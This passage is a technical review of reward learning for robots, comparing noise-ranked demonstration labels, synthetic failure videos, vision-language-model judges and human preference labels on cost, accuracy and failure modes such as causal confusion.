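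The policy trained with SSRR returned the ball 32 per cent faster than the demonstrations did. Slow returns are the kind of consistent weakness in demonstrations that noise can help correct. The paper's abstract also reports 40 per cent more topspin, but the measured downward acceleration rose by only 14 per cent. Spin may have risen by more than that, because gravity accounts for part of the acceleration. Still, the published measurements don't establish the 40 per cent figure.

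The new policy succeeded in 75 per cent of its strokes, compared with 20 per cent for AIRL. The speed and spin figures come from ten successful strokes only. Chen and colleagues did not run D-REX on the arm, so the experiment can't show whether fitting the curve helped more than ranking would have.

### Random behaviour is not the worst behaviour

*Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration* (Chen, Paleja and Gombolay, 2021) points out that the effect of noise depends on when it occurs. If a robot is idle for the first two seconds, random actions during that time do little harm compared with random actions in the middle of a manoeuvre. Two clips of the idle period can therefore get different labels even though neither is better.

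Behaviour can also be worse than random. A simulated cheetah that acts at random stays roughly in place, while one that runs backwards scores lower. D-REX's trajectories may contain no sustained backward running. A reward for speed in either direction would fit labels that rank fast forward running above staying in place, but it would reward running backwards as much as running forwards at the same speed.

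Their alternative, S3RR (Systematic Self-Supervised Reward Regression), makes the learner worse instead of its actions. It trains several AIRL policies under increasingly poor conditions and then fits a curve as SSRR does. In one version, the policies learn from ten, six, three or one demonstrations. Another reduces the networks from five layers to one. A third increases a penalty on the policy network's weights, which pushes many of them towards zero. Each level requires a full AIRL training run, so the compute needed grows with the number of levels.

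| Method | HalfCheetah: correlation | HalfCheetah: policy score | Ant: correlation | Ant: policy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S3RR, fewer demonstrations | 0.936 | 573 | 0.941 | 956 |
| S3RR, smaller networks | 0.977 | 4,968 | 0.816 | 944 |
| S3RR, larger weight penalty | 0.996 | 8,022 | 0.741 | 952 |
| SSRR with Noisy-AIRL | 0.941 | 2,853 | 0.970 | 3,944 |
| Best demonstration | | 1,246 | | 1,559 |

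On HalfCheetah, the weight penalty produced a policy that scored more than six times as high as the best demonstration and 2.8 times as high as SSRR. The comparison with SSRR is loose because SSRR's scores come from the 2020 study, which used different demonstrations. On Ant, all three versions scored below the average demonstration (1,298).

A learned reward can correlate highly with the true reward and still produce a poor policy. With fewer demonstrations, S3RR's learned reward had a correlation of 0.936 with the true reward on HalfCheetah, almost the same as SSRR's, but S3RR's policy scored less than half as much as the best demonstration. The policy may have found states where the learned reward was wrong.

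The assumption that a larger weight penalty makes the policy worse also failed. Chen and colleagues found that the policy performed well with penalties of 1 and 100 but acted randomly with 10. On the curve, the policy trained with a penalty of 100 ranked worst. This order was a guess about how the penalty would affect training, and a few test runs of each policy would have revealed the error.

### Weighting labels by the noise gap

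LERP, a 2023 method, keeps preference labels but uses the size of the gap between noise levels. Huo, Wang and Xu, in *Learning Noise-Induced Reward Functions for Surpassing Demonstrations in Imitation Learning*, assume that a demonstrator misjudges the reward by a random amount before every action. If that error follows a Gumbel distribution, a standard model of extreme values, the chance of choosing action a in state s is proportional to

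exp(λ Q(s, a)).

Q(s, a) is the best return still available after taking action a in state s, and λ is larger for a more accurate demonstrator. With λ = 2, a demonstrator is about 3,000 times less likely to choose an action that lowers that return by 5 points than one that lowers it by 1 point. D-REX's uniform noise picks either action with equal probability.

This is a more plausible model of careless mistakes, but it draws a new error for every decision, so it can't represent someone who always misjudges the same thing.

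Huo and colleagues weight each label in the loss by using the difference between the two noise levels. If the weight equalled that difference, for example, then with noise levels of 0, 0.25 and 1 and outer returns of 4 and 0, the best middle return would move from 2 to about 2.6. The noise levels now affect the result, as they should. But if the weights depend only on those levels, they will be the same for a task where performance collapses at 10 per cent noise and one where it holds up until 80 per cent. SSRR accounts for that difference between tasks by fitting a new curve for each one, which Huo and colleagues criticise as lacking a theoretical basis.

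The LERP paper reports that its method outperformed others on Atari and MuJoCo tasks. The paper also derives a condition for beating the demonstrator that, unlike the one for D-REX, doesn't require the reward to be a weighted sum of features.

### Robot arms and human demonstrators

Failed demonstrations are harder to rank by noise, because noise may improve them. *Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2021) mixed good demonstrations with failures, some worse than random. In some of the Reacher failures, the arm spun around and wasted energy without reaching its target. Random actions could interrupt the spinning, so the noisier trajectory might be the better one.

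Zhang and colleagues tested D-REX and SSRR on Reacher, Ant, and a task in which a simulated Panda arm and a real UR5e arm had to move a bottle past an obstacle without touching it. Their own method, which also used human-style rankings of 5 per cent of the demonstrations, scored higher than both in all four settings. D-REX's results on the real arm were unstable. Zhang and colleagues suggest that incorrect automatic rankings explain the poor results on Reacher and Ant. This is plausible, but final scores don't show how many labels were wrong.

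Tests with human demonstrators are harder to find than tests with partly trained agents. Brown and colleagues tried T-REX on recordings of novice Atari players, but they ranked those recordings by true score. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (2023) does add noise to a policy cloned from human demonstrations. The policy runs inside a learned model of how the robot moves, so no real machine has to act at random. Only trajectories that begin in the same state are compared, so an easy start can't make a noisy policy look good. The resulting labels are used to pre-train a reward model, but they depend on the dynamics model being accurate in the unusual states that random actions produce.

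In their 2025 capture-the-flag study, Crowley and colleagues used human demonstrations and real boats. They added noise to the choice among seven ready-made behaviours instead of to the steering, so even a fully random team attacked and guarded some of the time. They trained reward models only on trajectories with noise levels of 0.5 and above, then tested them on less noisy ones. Their method, SPLASH, predicted the true returns much more accurately than D-REX did from the same cloned policy.

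The boats won one game, lost one and drew one on the Charles River in Boston. They ran the cloned policy, not a policy trained on the learned reward, so the games show that the clone works outside the simulator but don't test the reward that SPLASH learned from its labels.

Recent work on manipulation offers only indirect evidence about the ordering. *AWLS* (2026), a method for learning from demonstrations of mixed quality, adds noise to expert policies for simulated robot hands but doesn't use noise-ranked labels. Each disturbance partly carries over to the next step, so the hand drifts instead of trembling. The researchers chose a noise level that cut the success rate from nearly 100 per cent to below 20 per cent while keeping the movements close to the original task.

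That large drop is a good sign for comparisons between clean and very noisy behaviour, but it doesn't show what happens at noise levels in between. Pan and colleagues warn that performance may not fall steadily with noise in more complex domains. To check this for a robot hand, someone could run the clone 20 times at each of five noise levels and count the successes. A program could make these 100 success-or-failure judgements if the task has a clear end state.

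## What other labels can be had without asking a person?

Adding random actions is one of several ways to rank behaviour automatically. A program can also rank a learner's later attempts above its earlier ones, assuming the learner improves, or alter recordings of successes to turn them into failures. Another option is to use a vision-language model, a neural network that takes in both pictures and text, to judge which of two clips is better. This is the most flexible of these methods because it works on any two clips. The best vision-language models now rank failed, mediocre and successful attempts in roughly the right order, but such models have done badly when success depends on contact.

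### Ranking a learner's attempts by date

An agent that is learning a task usually improves, so a late attempt should beat an early one. Brown and colleagues tested this with T-REX. They trained agents on three simulated robots, saved a copy of each agent every 5 training steps for 500 steps, and recorded one trajectory from each copy. They then ranked the worst of these trajectories by when they were recorded during training instead of by true return. The table shows how far the robots travelled.

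| Robot and trajectories used | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | T-REX, ranked by date |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, worst 9 | 12.5 | 46.9 | 51.4 |
| HalfCheetah, worst 12 | 45.0 | 61.6 | 54.9 |
| HalfCheetah, worst 24 | 89.9 | 143.4 | 154.7 |
| Hopper, worst 9 | 3.7 | 15.1 | 10.7 |
| Hopper, worst 12 | 5.4 | 10.1 | 11.4 |
| Hopper, worst 18 | 8.0 | 15.8 | 11.2 |
| Ant, worst 12 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 5.6 |
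| Ant, worst 40 | 54.6 | 7.3 | 1.3 |

Ranking by date did better than the true ranking in four of the eight rows, though it covered about 30 per cent less distance in two of the Hopper tests. Some of these differences are probably due to chance. In the third HalfCheetah row, for example, the standard deviation was 57 with dates and 4 with the true ranking. Both rankings failed badly on the larger Ant set, so ranking by date can't be the main cause of that failure. The paper reports that date-ranked T-REX beat GAIL everywhere except on the larger Ant set, but in its results GAIL was also ahead on the last Hopper set, with a score of 12.6.

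The experiment still depended on the true reward, because the agents improved by training on it and the researchers used it to pick out the worst trajectories. Anyone who has such a reward can train a robot on it directly. Ranking by date would be more useful with a learner whose goal the robot doesn't know, such as a person practising a new skill, but Brown and colleagues didn't test that or compare the labels with human ones.

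A person's progress may also be less regular. Occasional setbacks should do little harm, since T-REX still works when some pairs are mislabelled. A long plateau is worse, because labels from it are no better than guesses. And if a bad habit grows with practice, the labels will favour it.

### Making failures out of successes

Most large collections of robot recordings contain few failures, because people made them to show robots what to do. In *ReWiND*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) make failures from successful videos by playing them forwards to frame i and then backwards for k frames:

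o₁, …, oᵢ, oᵢ₋₁, …, oᵢ₋ₖ.

If the video is rewound from frame i, just after the robot has grasped a cup, the robot appears to grasp the cup and then lose it. The reward model learns to predict progress, which rises by 1/T with each frame of a T-frame video and falls at the same rate during the rewound part. In a 100-frame video, progress rises to 0.6 by frame 60 and falls to 0.4 after rewinding 20 frames.

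The researchers tested the reward model on failed, nearly successful and successful attempts by agents learning 17 simulated tasks that the model had not trained on. The model's ranking of these attempts had a correlation of 0.82 with the correct order, compared with 0.56 for a version trained without rewinding. This is good evidence for the method, because the failures came from real attempts by agents rather than from rewound videos. On a pair of real robot arms, an hour of practice with the learned reward raised the average success rate on five tasks from 12 to 68 per cent. A person still had to reset the scene and signal each success, which earned the robot a bonus.

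Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, alter examples in two other ways. They cut a successful video short, so that the robot seems to stop before finishing, or they keep the video and change the instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a partial success at "place pepper in the shelf" and a complete failure at "clean the pot on the stove". Language models write the new instructions and score each video from 1 to 5, and then an automatic check rejects examples whose score doesn't fit.

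These two methods train on scores, but an altered video can also supply a preference label. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz et al., 2026) labels a forward clip as better than its rewound version, and a video of the requested task as better than a video of another task. It also pairs successful attempts with real failures. The program reduces both videos in a pair to eight frames so that their length can't reveal which is better.

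The researchers tested the model on 976 new recordings and measured how well its scores ranked failed, mediocre and successful attempts at the same task. They used Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so random guessing would get about 0 and a perfect order would get 1.

| What the reward model learned from | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Progress in successful videos | 0.31 |
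| The same, plus preference labels without real failures | 0.54 |
| The same, plus preference labels with real failures | 0.64 |

Altered and mismatched videos thus provided most of the improvement, but they did not make real failures redundant.

### How lifelike are these failures?

Each method of generating bad behaviour produces a particular kind of failure and leaves out others. The entries below follow from how the methods work.

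| Method | What the failure looks like | What it rarely or never shows |
|---|---|---|
| Adding random actions | Jerky, aimless movement | Skilful pursuit of the wrong goal |
| Rewinding | The robot undoes its own progress | Objects falling, spilling or breaking |
| Cutting short | The robot stops too early | A wrong movement |
| Changing the instruction | A good performance of another task | A clumsy attempt at the right task |

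Adding random actions requires running the robot or a simulator. This takes more work than editing a video and may be dangerous, but the consequences are physically real. If the arm jolts a full cup, the water spills. In a rewound video, spilled water flows back into the cup, and a lifted cup returns neatly to the table. Zhang and colleagues accept that some rewound clips are physically impossible, but argue that these clips do no harm because the robot will never produce anything like them.

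A bigger problem is that every frame of a rewound or shortened video comes from a success, so no frame shows a smashed cup or a gripper that has closed beside the handle. Real failures often involve such states. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) mentions a peg that stops just short of its hole and a gripper that looks closed but never touches the part.

Their benchmark also shows that skill at spotting constructed failures can fail to transfer to natural ones. It measures balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a model identifies correctly, so guessing scores 0.5. Guardian, a model fine-tuned to detect robot errors, scored 0.85 on data from its own developers' benchmark, where the failures were made by editing successful recordings. It scored 0.50 on data from another source, which contained a real arm's natural successes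 and failures.

RoboReward's results show a similar gap. When Lee and colleagues left all the altered examples out of training, the average error on the five-point scale rose from 0.85 to 1.45 across their benchmark. But on the part with real robots' natural failures, which people scored, the error was 0.80 without the altered examples and 0.81 with them. The researchers attribute this to the natural failures in the training set all coming from one type of robot, so that the model needed the altered examples to cope with other robots. That may be true, but the rest of the benchmark consists of successes and failures altered by the same program. People checked the labels on those examples, so they should be correct, but the examples don't test how the model handles natural failures on other robots.

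Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, examined three leading reward models for robots and found that they over-rewarded behaviour that people would penalise, including unsafe contact and shortcuts that only appeared to complete the task. Including even a modest amount of real bad behaviour in the training data improved the models' agreement with people.

Lee and colleagues also compared their model, RoboReward, with a human judge. A real robot arm practised two tasks, and either a person or the model rewarded each attempt. When the person gave the rewards, success rose from 5 to 75 per cent at moving a toy monkey and from 10 to 90 per cent at opening a drawer. When RoboReward gave them, it rose to 50 and 80 per cent. Each task had only 20 test attempts, so the gap on the drawer task is just two attempts, but the five-attempt gap on the monkey task is harder to dismiss as chance.

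### A vision-language model as the rater

Early attempts to get rewards from vision-language models measured how similar a camera image was to a written description of the task. *Preference VLM* (2025) describes this reward as often too coarse for manipulation. Asking for a comparison works better. In *RL-VLM-F*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) generate preference labels while the agent trains:

1. A program picks two random images from the agent's recent behaviour and gives them to the model together with one sentence describing the goal.
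2. The model describes and compares how well each image achieves the goal.
3. A second prompt contains that analysis and asks for a label: first image, second image or no clear difference.
4. The program drops the pairs with no clear difference and fits a reward model to the rest with the Bradley–Terry loss.

Only the goal sentence in the prompt changes from task to task. Wang and colleagues tested the method on seven simulated tasks, from balancing a pole to folding a cloth, and found that comparisons worked better than having the model score each image from 0 to 1. *TrustRoboReward* (2026) reports that comparisons of robot videos also agree better with human judgements than scores do. It adds that the same model often gives one video a higher score but picks the other when comparing the two.

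The method assumes that the images show how good the behaviour is. A single image of a cup on a shelf doesn't show whether the robot spilled water on the way, so later methods mostly use video. *R2S-Eval* has a model describe the smoothness, visible effort and other features of two videos separately, then compare the descriptions. The video order is random, so a model's bias toward the first option doesn't consistently favour any robot.

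Some recent judges agree well with people. *RoboAlign-R1* (2026) trained a judge whose ranking of robot videos matched the human ranking on 87.6 per cent of pairs. All 1,225 pairs came from 50 videos, so the figure is less certain than it would be with 1,225 independent pairs.

### Describing before judging

A common error is to assume that the robot did what the instruction says. In *D&A*, Memmel, Yin and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.3 to reward a robot for "unfolding the shirt" in a video where the robot was folding it. The model wrote a program that rewarded any change between frames, so folding counted as progress towards unfolding.

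To fix this, they separate description from assessment. The model first lists all the objects in the scene, relevant or not. In a separate call, it describes what the robot does with those objects, without access to the instruction. In a final call, it gets the instruction and the description but no video, writes down what success would look like, and scores each moment from 0 to 1.

The researchers tested the parts of this method on Robometer's recordings with one of Google's smaller models. Asking directly for scores gave a Kendall's tau of 0.49. Hiding the instruction without first listing the objects gave 0.46, because the descriptions left out things that mattered. The full method reached 0.63, close to the 0.64 of Robometer, which was trained on a million trajectories. Stronger models beat Robometer, with 0.71 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.73 for Gemini 4 Argon. If there were no ties, a tau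 of 0.73 would put about 87 per cent of pairs in the right order. But many of those pairs compare a success with a failure, which is easier than comparing two good attempts.

The scores can also train a real robot. An arm meant to put fruit in a bowl kept grasping an ice-cream cone instead and succeeded 10 per cent of the time. After about 90 minutes of practice on this method's scores, it succeeded every time. With TOPReward, an earlier method that uses the probability a model assigns to the answer "True", the arm succeeded only 5 per cent of the time, because failed attempts also received a high reward.

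### Where the judges go wrong

FailBench is the broadest test of whether models can recognise success. It contains 2,197 attempts from 14 sources, with labels from the original data providers. The best of 13 models, Gemini 3 Flash, had an average balanced accuracy of 0.77, so it was wrong about one time in four. Models did well when they only had to see which object had moved. On assembly tasks, where a part may be a millimetre from its proper place, none scored above 0.60. Navasardyan and colleagues did not test GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4 Argon, which may do better.

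Several obvious remedies helped little. A vote among the three strongest models scored 0.78, against 0.76 for the best one alone, and only 0.55 on assembly. Longer reasoning did not help, and wrong answers tended to come with longer reasoning. Cropping the video to the region that decides the outcome raised the average from 0.773 to 0.797, correcting 223 judgements but making 160 others wrong. Cropping also can't supply evidence that the video doesn't show. Liang and colleagues note that Robometer has no direct information about contact forces or grasp stability, and so may miss a failure until it becomes visible.

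The models in FailBench tended to answer "success" when the evidence was ambiguous. In *OSCAR* (2026), GPT-5 erred in the opposite direction, correctly identifying 90 per cent of failures but only 66 per cent of successes in 100 clips of real robots. This may be because the prompt limited "success" to cases where the robot had fully completed the task.

When a robot rarely succeeds, even a judge that accepts few failures can produce success labels that are mostly wrong. If a robot succeeded in 50 of 1,000 attempts, a judge with GPT-5's error rates would correctly label 33 of the successes, but it would also label 95 of the 950 failures as successes. Nearly three quarters of the attempts it labelled successful would be failures. Random mistakes would mostly slow learning down, but if the judge consistently accepted one kind of near miss, the robot could learn to produce it.

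### What the models still need from people

Someone has to write the goal, and a short sentence leaves a lot out. "Put the cup on the shelf" doesn't specify how fast the arm should move or how close it may come to a person. A model may fill such gaps with common sense, but it has no access to a particular user's preferences. RL-VLM-F uses the same sentence to produce every label, so careless wording affects all of them.

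People also have to check the judge on the specific task, because its accuracy varies widely between tasks. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.90 on one of FailBench's sources and 0.60 on two others. The check needs natural failures and successes, labeled by people who could see what the camera missed.

Human labels may be most valuable for the pairs that a model can't rank. Wang and colleagues discard these pairs, and so does *Real-World Offline Reinforcement Learning from Vision Language Model Feedback* (2024), which applies the same method to recorded behaviour. Some of them may show two good attempts that differ in a way the user cares about, such as one being faster and the other smoother. But people disagree more when two attempts are close in quality, so some labels would depend on which person the robot asked.

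## How do the sources compare, and can they be combined?

Noise-ranked labels take almost no human time, but they need demonstrations and can't capture what a particular person wants. People's answers can capture this, but collecting them takes minutes to hours of work per task. Combining the sources usually helps because demonstrations or automatic labels teach the robot roughly what the task is, so people can spend their time on what is still unclear. In one set of simulations, a single demonstration cut the number of questions by half or more. But with any of these sources alone, a reward model can still fit its labels by relying on a feature that only happens to accompany good behaviour.

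### The same measures for each source

| | People judge random pairs | People judge chosen pairs | Noise-ranked labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human time | Seconds per pair of short clips; about five hours for an Atari game | Usually fewer answers, but often harder ones, and sometimes a wait | None for comparisons; minutes to hours for demonstrations |
| Money | About $36 per Atari game in 2017 | Less, if people answer as quickly | Only the cost of the demonstrations |
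| Computation | Training the agent | The same, plus a search for each question | The same, plus cloning and about 100 noisy runs |
| Demonstrations | Not needed | Not needed | Essential |
| Label accuracy | 90 to 95% on short Atari clips; 59 to 88% on whole games | Lower if the rule picks close pairs | High for very different noise levels, poor for similar ones |
| Behaviour better than the demonstrator's | People can label it once the agent produces it | People can label it earlier, if a program can compose it | No labels; the reward model has to extrapolate |
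| Personal preference | Yes, if the user is the rater | Yes, often with fewer answers | Only as far as the demonstrations show it |

Choosing the pairs has its own column because it changes the effort each answer takes, but it can be combined with untrained raters, who can answer chosen questions as well as random ones. A selection rule would add little to noise-ranked labels, because the program produces them without human effort and most of them narrow down the reward in the same direction.

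The accuracy figures come from very different tests. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) reports that its contractors mislabelled 5 to 10 per cent of pairs of 1.7-second clips. The figures for whole games are the accuracy of majority votes in the Mechanical Turk test of T-REX. The accuracy of noise-ranked labels depends on the gap between the noise levels and on how good the cloned policy is.

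A low error rate doesn't guarantee a useful reward either, because labels may express exactly what the rater values in a single clip and still teach the wrong behaviour. In Pong and Breakout, Ibarz and colleagues' rater prioritized hitting the ball over scoring points, and the learned reward sometimes made it worthwhile to drop the ball and collect an easy hit at the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the player explores a dangerous temple, the rater punished deaths, which the game's score doesn't, and the agent became passive.

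### Hours and dollars

Christiano and colleagues estimate $36 for 5,000 labels, or about 0.7 cents each, excluding the time spent recruiting and instructing people. The same job would take nearly seven hours instead of five at the rate Ibarz and colleagues allow for, 750 answers an hour. Both the $36 and the $25 computing cost are 2017 prices. Wages and computing prices change at different rates, so hours are a safer basis for comparison than dollars.

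Noise-ranked labels require a demonstrator's time instead of raters' time. Ibarz and colleagues used three to nine recorded playthroughs per game by an expert game tester, which at the game's normal speed total between 12 minutes for Breakout and 84 for Q\*bert. Recording them takes less time than making thousands of comparisons, but it requires someone who can play, and judging play takes less skill than playing. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which people trained an agent only by giving feedback on its actions, and the agent ended up playing better than they did.

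*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) notes that most preference-learning research in robotics uses a synthetic oracle because human answers are too expensive. Most published savings are therefore reductions in simulated answers, not in people's time.

### 66 rankings against thousands of labels

Brown and colleagues compared T-REX with Ibarz and colleagues' method, which combines demonstrations with labels collected throughout training. T-REX needed at most 66 comparisons and beat its best demonstration in seven of eight games. By Brown and colleagues' count, the other method used 3,400 labels and beat its best demonstration in three of nine. For several reasons, this is weak evidence that T-REX gets better results with about a fiftieth as many labels.

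The demonstrations were very unequal. On average, those in the Ibarz study scored 38 times as much as the ones T-REX received, so beating them was much harder. In Q\*bert, the best demonstration scored 99,450 in one study and 800 in the other. Comparing the agents' scores directly is fairer, and T-REX was ahead in three of the seven games that both studies used:

- **Q\*bert:** T-REX's agent got its points from the repeatable trick of luring an enemy off the pyramid.
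- **Seaquest:** The other agent never learned to bring its submarine to the surface. Ibarz and colleagues blame this on their decision to hide the end of each game from the agent, which held back every version of their method.
- **Breakout:** The score quoted for the other method comes from runs with extra automatic labels, which made results worse in this game.

The T-REX scores are also the best of three training runs, while the other scores are averages. The two methods used different learning algorithms, and the Ibarz study's algorithm explicitly trains the agent to prefer the demonstrator's actions.

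The count of 3,400 labels is also wrong, because Ibarz and colleagues state that the scores come from their full schedule of 6,800 labels. Correcting the number makes T-REX's reduction in labels look even larger, but ranking two whole games takes far longer than choosing between two short clips. At 750 answers an hour, 3,400 labels take about four and a half hours. The 66 comparisons would take just as long if each needed four minutes. With six workers judging every pair, as in the Mechanical Turk test, they would take that long at only 41 seconds per answer.

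For the scores in this comparison, T-REX's ranking and the other method's labels both came from the true reward rather than from people. T-REX did much worse in Enduro when people did the ranking.

Ibarz and colleagues picked the clips for their 3,400 labels at random, although Brown and colleagues call these labels active queries. Ibarz and colleagues had tried choosing clips on which several reward models disagreed, as Christiano and colleagues did, but found that this worked no better than random selection and slowed training. The comparison therefore can't show whether ranked demonstrations beat well-chosen queries. A fair test would give both methods the same demonstrations, the same learning algorithm and the same amount of time from the same people.

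### Demonstrations first, then questions

DemPref, a method that Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, introduced, uses demonstrations to form a rough belief about the reward and then asks questions to refine it. As in other work on choosing questions, the reward is a weighted sum of features. If Φ is the total of the features over all demonstrations, the starting belief is

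belief(w) ∝ exp(β w · Φ) × prior(w).

β sets how much weight the robot gives to the demonstrations. Bıyık and colleagues, who developed the method further, normally use 0.02. Suppose the demonstrations score 50 points more under one list of weights than under another. The first list then becomes exp(0.02 × 50), or about 2.7, times as likely as the second. If the two lists started out equally likely, their probabilities are now 73 and 27 per cent, and a few answers can still reverse that. With β = 1, the factor would be about 5 × 10²¹, and no realistic number of answers could correct a clumsy demonstration.

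The formula is a simplification because it favours weights that give the demonstration a high score, even if another trajectory would score much higher under the same weights. For example, a drive at moderate speed scores fairly well under a reward for speed alone, although a person who cared only about speed would have driven faster.

It makes sense to collect demonstrations before asking questions, because the robot can design its questions around what it already knows. A demonstration carries the same information whenever the person gives it, since the robot doesn't choose what the person demonstrates. If the demonstration has shown that the person wants the arm to stay low, the robot can ask how close the arm may come to an obstacle. If it had asked first, it might have wasted the question on height.

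Bıyık and colleagues turn this into a proof that starting with demonstrations yields at least as much information as the reverse order. The argument is sound for a single question but less secure for a series, because the robot picks the best next question each time, which doesn't guarantee the best series. Their simulations also favoured starting with demonstrations.

In simulation, the robot learned the reward as well from one demonstration and ten questions as from 30 questions alone in a driving task, 35 in a moon-landing game and 20 in a task with a Fetch arm. Three demonstrations were better than one in the moon-landing game and, early on, in the driving task. They were worse on the arm, probably because good demonstrations are harder to produce there and several poor ones make the robot confident in the wrong reward. Volume removal chose all these questions and can pick uninformative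 pairs, so a demonstration might replace fewer questions with a better selection rule.

The physical-arm test with the 45-second waits compared DemPref, using one demonstration and 15 questions, with a system that learned from five demonstrations alone. Fifteen people used both to teach a Fetch arm to reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle and staying low. The researchers had chosen these numbers of demonstrations and questions so that both systems would learn about equally well from a simulated person. The real participants judged that the arm did the task significantly better when trained with DemPref (p = 0.02), and significantly more of them would choose DemPref again. Training took each person about half an hour.

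The arm that learned only from demonstrations often didn't reach for the goal. It had given too much weight to avoiding the obstacle, so when the researchers moved the obstacle closer in a test scene, the arm stayed away from both the obstacle and the goal. The awkward keyboard controls may explain why the two methods performed equally well in simulation but clearly differed in practice. The study shows that adding questions improves on demonstrations alone, but it can't show whether adding a demonstration improves on questions alone, because nobody used a system with only questions.

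Palan and colleagues also tested reusing the demonstration in each question. The person ranks the demonstration together with two new trajectories, and the top-ranked one replaces the demonstration in the next round. This helped most when the demonstration was poor. After ten such rounds in the driving task, the robot had learned as much as from about 20 ordinary questions if the demonstration was good, and as much as from well over 25 if it was poor. However, a simulated person did the ranking, and ranking three trajectories is more work than picking one of two.

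### Automatic labels first, then people

Ibarz and colleagues combine demonstrations and comparisons without a list of features. They train a policy to imitate the demonstrator, let it play, and ask for labels on 500 pairs of clips from its play. In some experiments, a program also pairs each of those 1,000 clips with a random clip from the demonstrations and labels the demonstration clip as better. People or a synthetic oracle then supply up to 6,300 more labels while the agent trains.

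Like noise-ranked labels, these automatic labels assume that the demonstrator is better than whatever it is compared with. Ibarz and colleagues limit the errors this can cause by using only clips from before the agent has practised. The agent may well surpass the demonstrator later, and a rule that always preferred the demonstrations would then hold it back.

The largest saving was in Q\*bert, where an agent with demonstrations and about 1,100 labels did better than one with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations. Including the 84 minutes spent on demonstrations, human time fell from nine hours to about three. Across the games, demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score. They made no clear difference in several games, and they hurt performance in Enduro because the agent easily outplayed the expert.

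Most of that saving came from the demonstrations themselves. The automatic labels helped in three games with difficult exploration (Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye), hurt in Breakout, and made no significant difference in most others. In Breakout, the human player had never used the best tactic, sending the ball through a gap in the wall to destroy bricks from behind, so labels favoring the demonstrations discouraged the agent from using it.

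Other methods begin with a reward that a person or program has written. *Residual Reward Models* starts from a simple hand-written reward and learns a correction from comparisons. With 400 answers from five volunteers, a simulated arm learned to open a window faster and more reliably than with PEBBLE, which starts without such a reward. *CLIFT* (2026), a method for training humanoid robots, has a vision-language model propose several rewards and uses a small set of human comparisons to select among them. Choosing from a short list takes far fewer answers than learning a reward from nothing. Picking one of 16 candidates could take as few as four answers, if each were correct and ruled out half of the remaining candidates. But selection can't remove a flaw that every candidate shares. *CLIFT* then trains one reward model for all the tasks, so a judgement about a good grasp in one task can help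 in another.

Merker and colleagues' method comes closest to asking people only about what the robot hasn't yet learned, because the robot identifies which features it learned poorly from the demonstrations and asks about those. The 2023 method that pre-trains a reward model on noise-ranked labels could do something similar. Those labels already train the model to rank random behaviour low, so people can concentrate on comparing competent attempts.

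### Right answers for the wrong reason

A reward model can predict nearly every label correctly and still teach the robot the wrong behaviour. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* with three simulated robot tasks: feeding a patient, scratching a patient's itch, and touching a target with an arm (Reacher). They added noise to expert policies at six levels, then used the true reward to label the better trajectory in every pair from a set of 324, which gave 52,326 error-free labels per task.

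| Task | Correct on new pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 93% | 1% | 97% |

The feeding task shows how this happens. Let y be the spoon's position relative to the mouth, negative in front of the face and positive towards the back of the head. The reward should include −|y| so that the robot minimises the distance. While the spoon is in front of the face, −|y| equals y. In most of the trajectories the spoon approached from the front, so a reward for increasing y fitted the labels almost perfectly. The robot trained on the learned reward moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. That reward gave it 277 points, compared with 124 for a robot that fed the patient properly.

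More labels of the same kind can't distinguish between two explanations that agree on nearly every recorded trajectory. Removing irrelevant inputs doesn't help much either, because the spoon's position is relevant. It did help in Reacher, where the reward model had relied on joint speed and the arm learned to spin. On HalfCheetah, however, where the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, the learned reward stopped favouring the worse policy once there were enough labels.

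Tien and colleagues also added the kinds of labelling mistakes people make. In some cases the policies got much worse while the reward model's accuracy on new pairs stayed high. A reward model that ranked 99.5 per cent of pairs correctly could produce a worse policy than one that ranked 98.5 per cent correctly. Accuracy on held-out labels is therefore a poor way to decide whether a reward model is ready.

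None of the label sources solves this problem. Untrained raters would label the feeding clips correctly, but they can't object to a spoon behind the head if no clip shows it. A selection rule can only choose from existing clips. Noise-ranked labels come from this same kind of trajectory. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes a related case in which a video game always placed a coin on the right during training, and agents learned to run right instead of fetching the coin.

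Continuing to collect labels during training is the most promising remedy. Once the robot starts reaching behind the patient's head, a rater can reject that behaviour. Ibarz and colleagues trained new agents on finished reward models with no further labels. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the agents exploited flaws in the reward models, and their predicted reward rose while their scores collapsed. When labelling continued during training, such exploitation didn't persist.

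Continued labelling still fails if the reward model lacks the information the rater's choice was based on. In one of Tien and colleagues' tests, the feeding robot succeeded 97 per cent of the time when the reward model had data on the food, and 4 per cent when it didn't. Without that data, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way.

### One hour for a household task

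Suppose a person wants a robot arm to put cups on a shelf, has already recorded ten demonstrations and can spare an hour. If comparing two ten-second clips side by side takes about 15 seconds, the hour allows at most 240 comparisons. Christiano and colleagues used 700 for each simulated robot, so the reward model has to learn the basics of the task from automatic labels.

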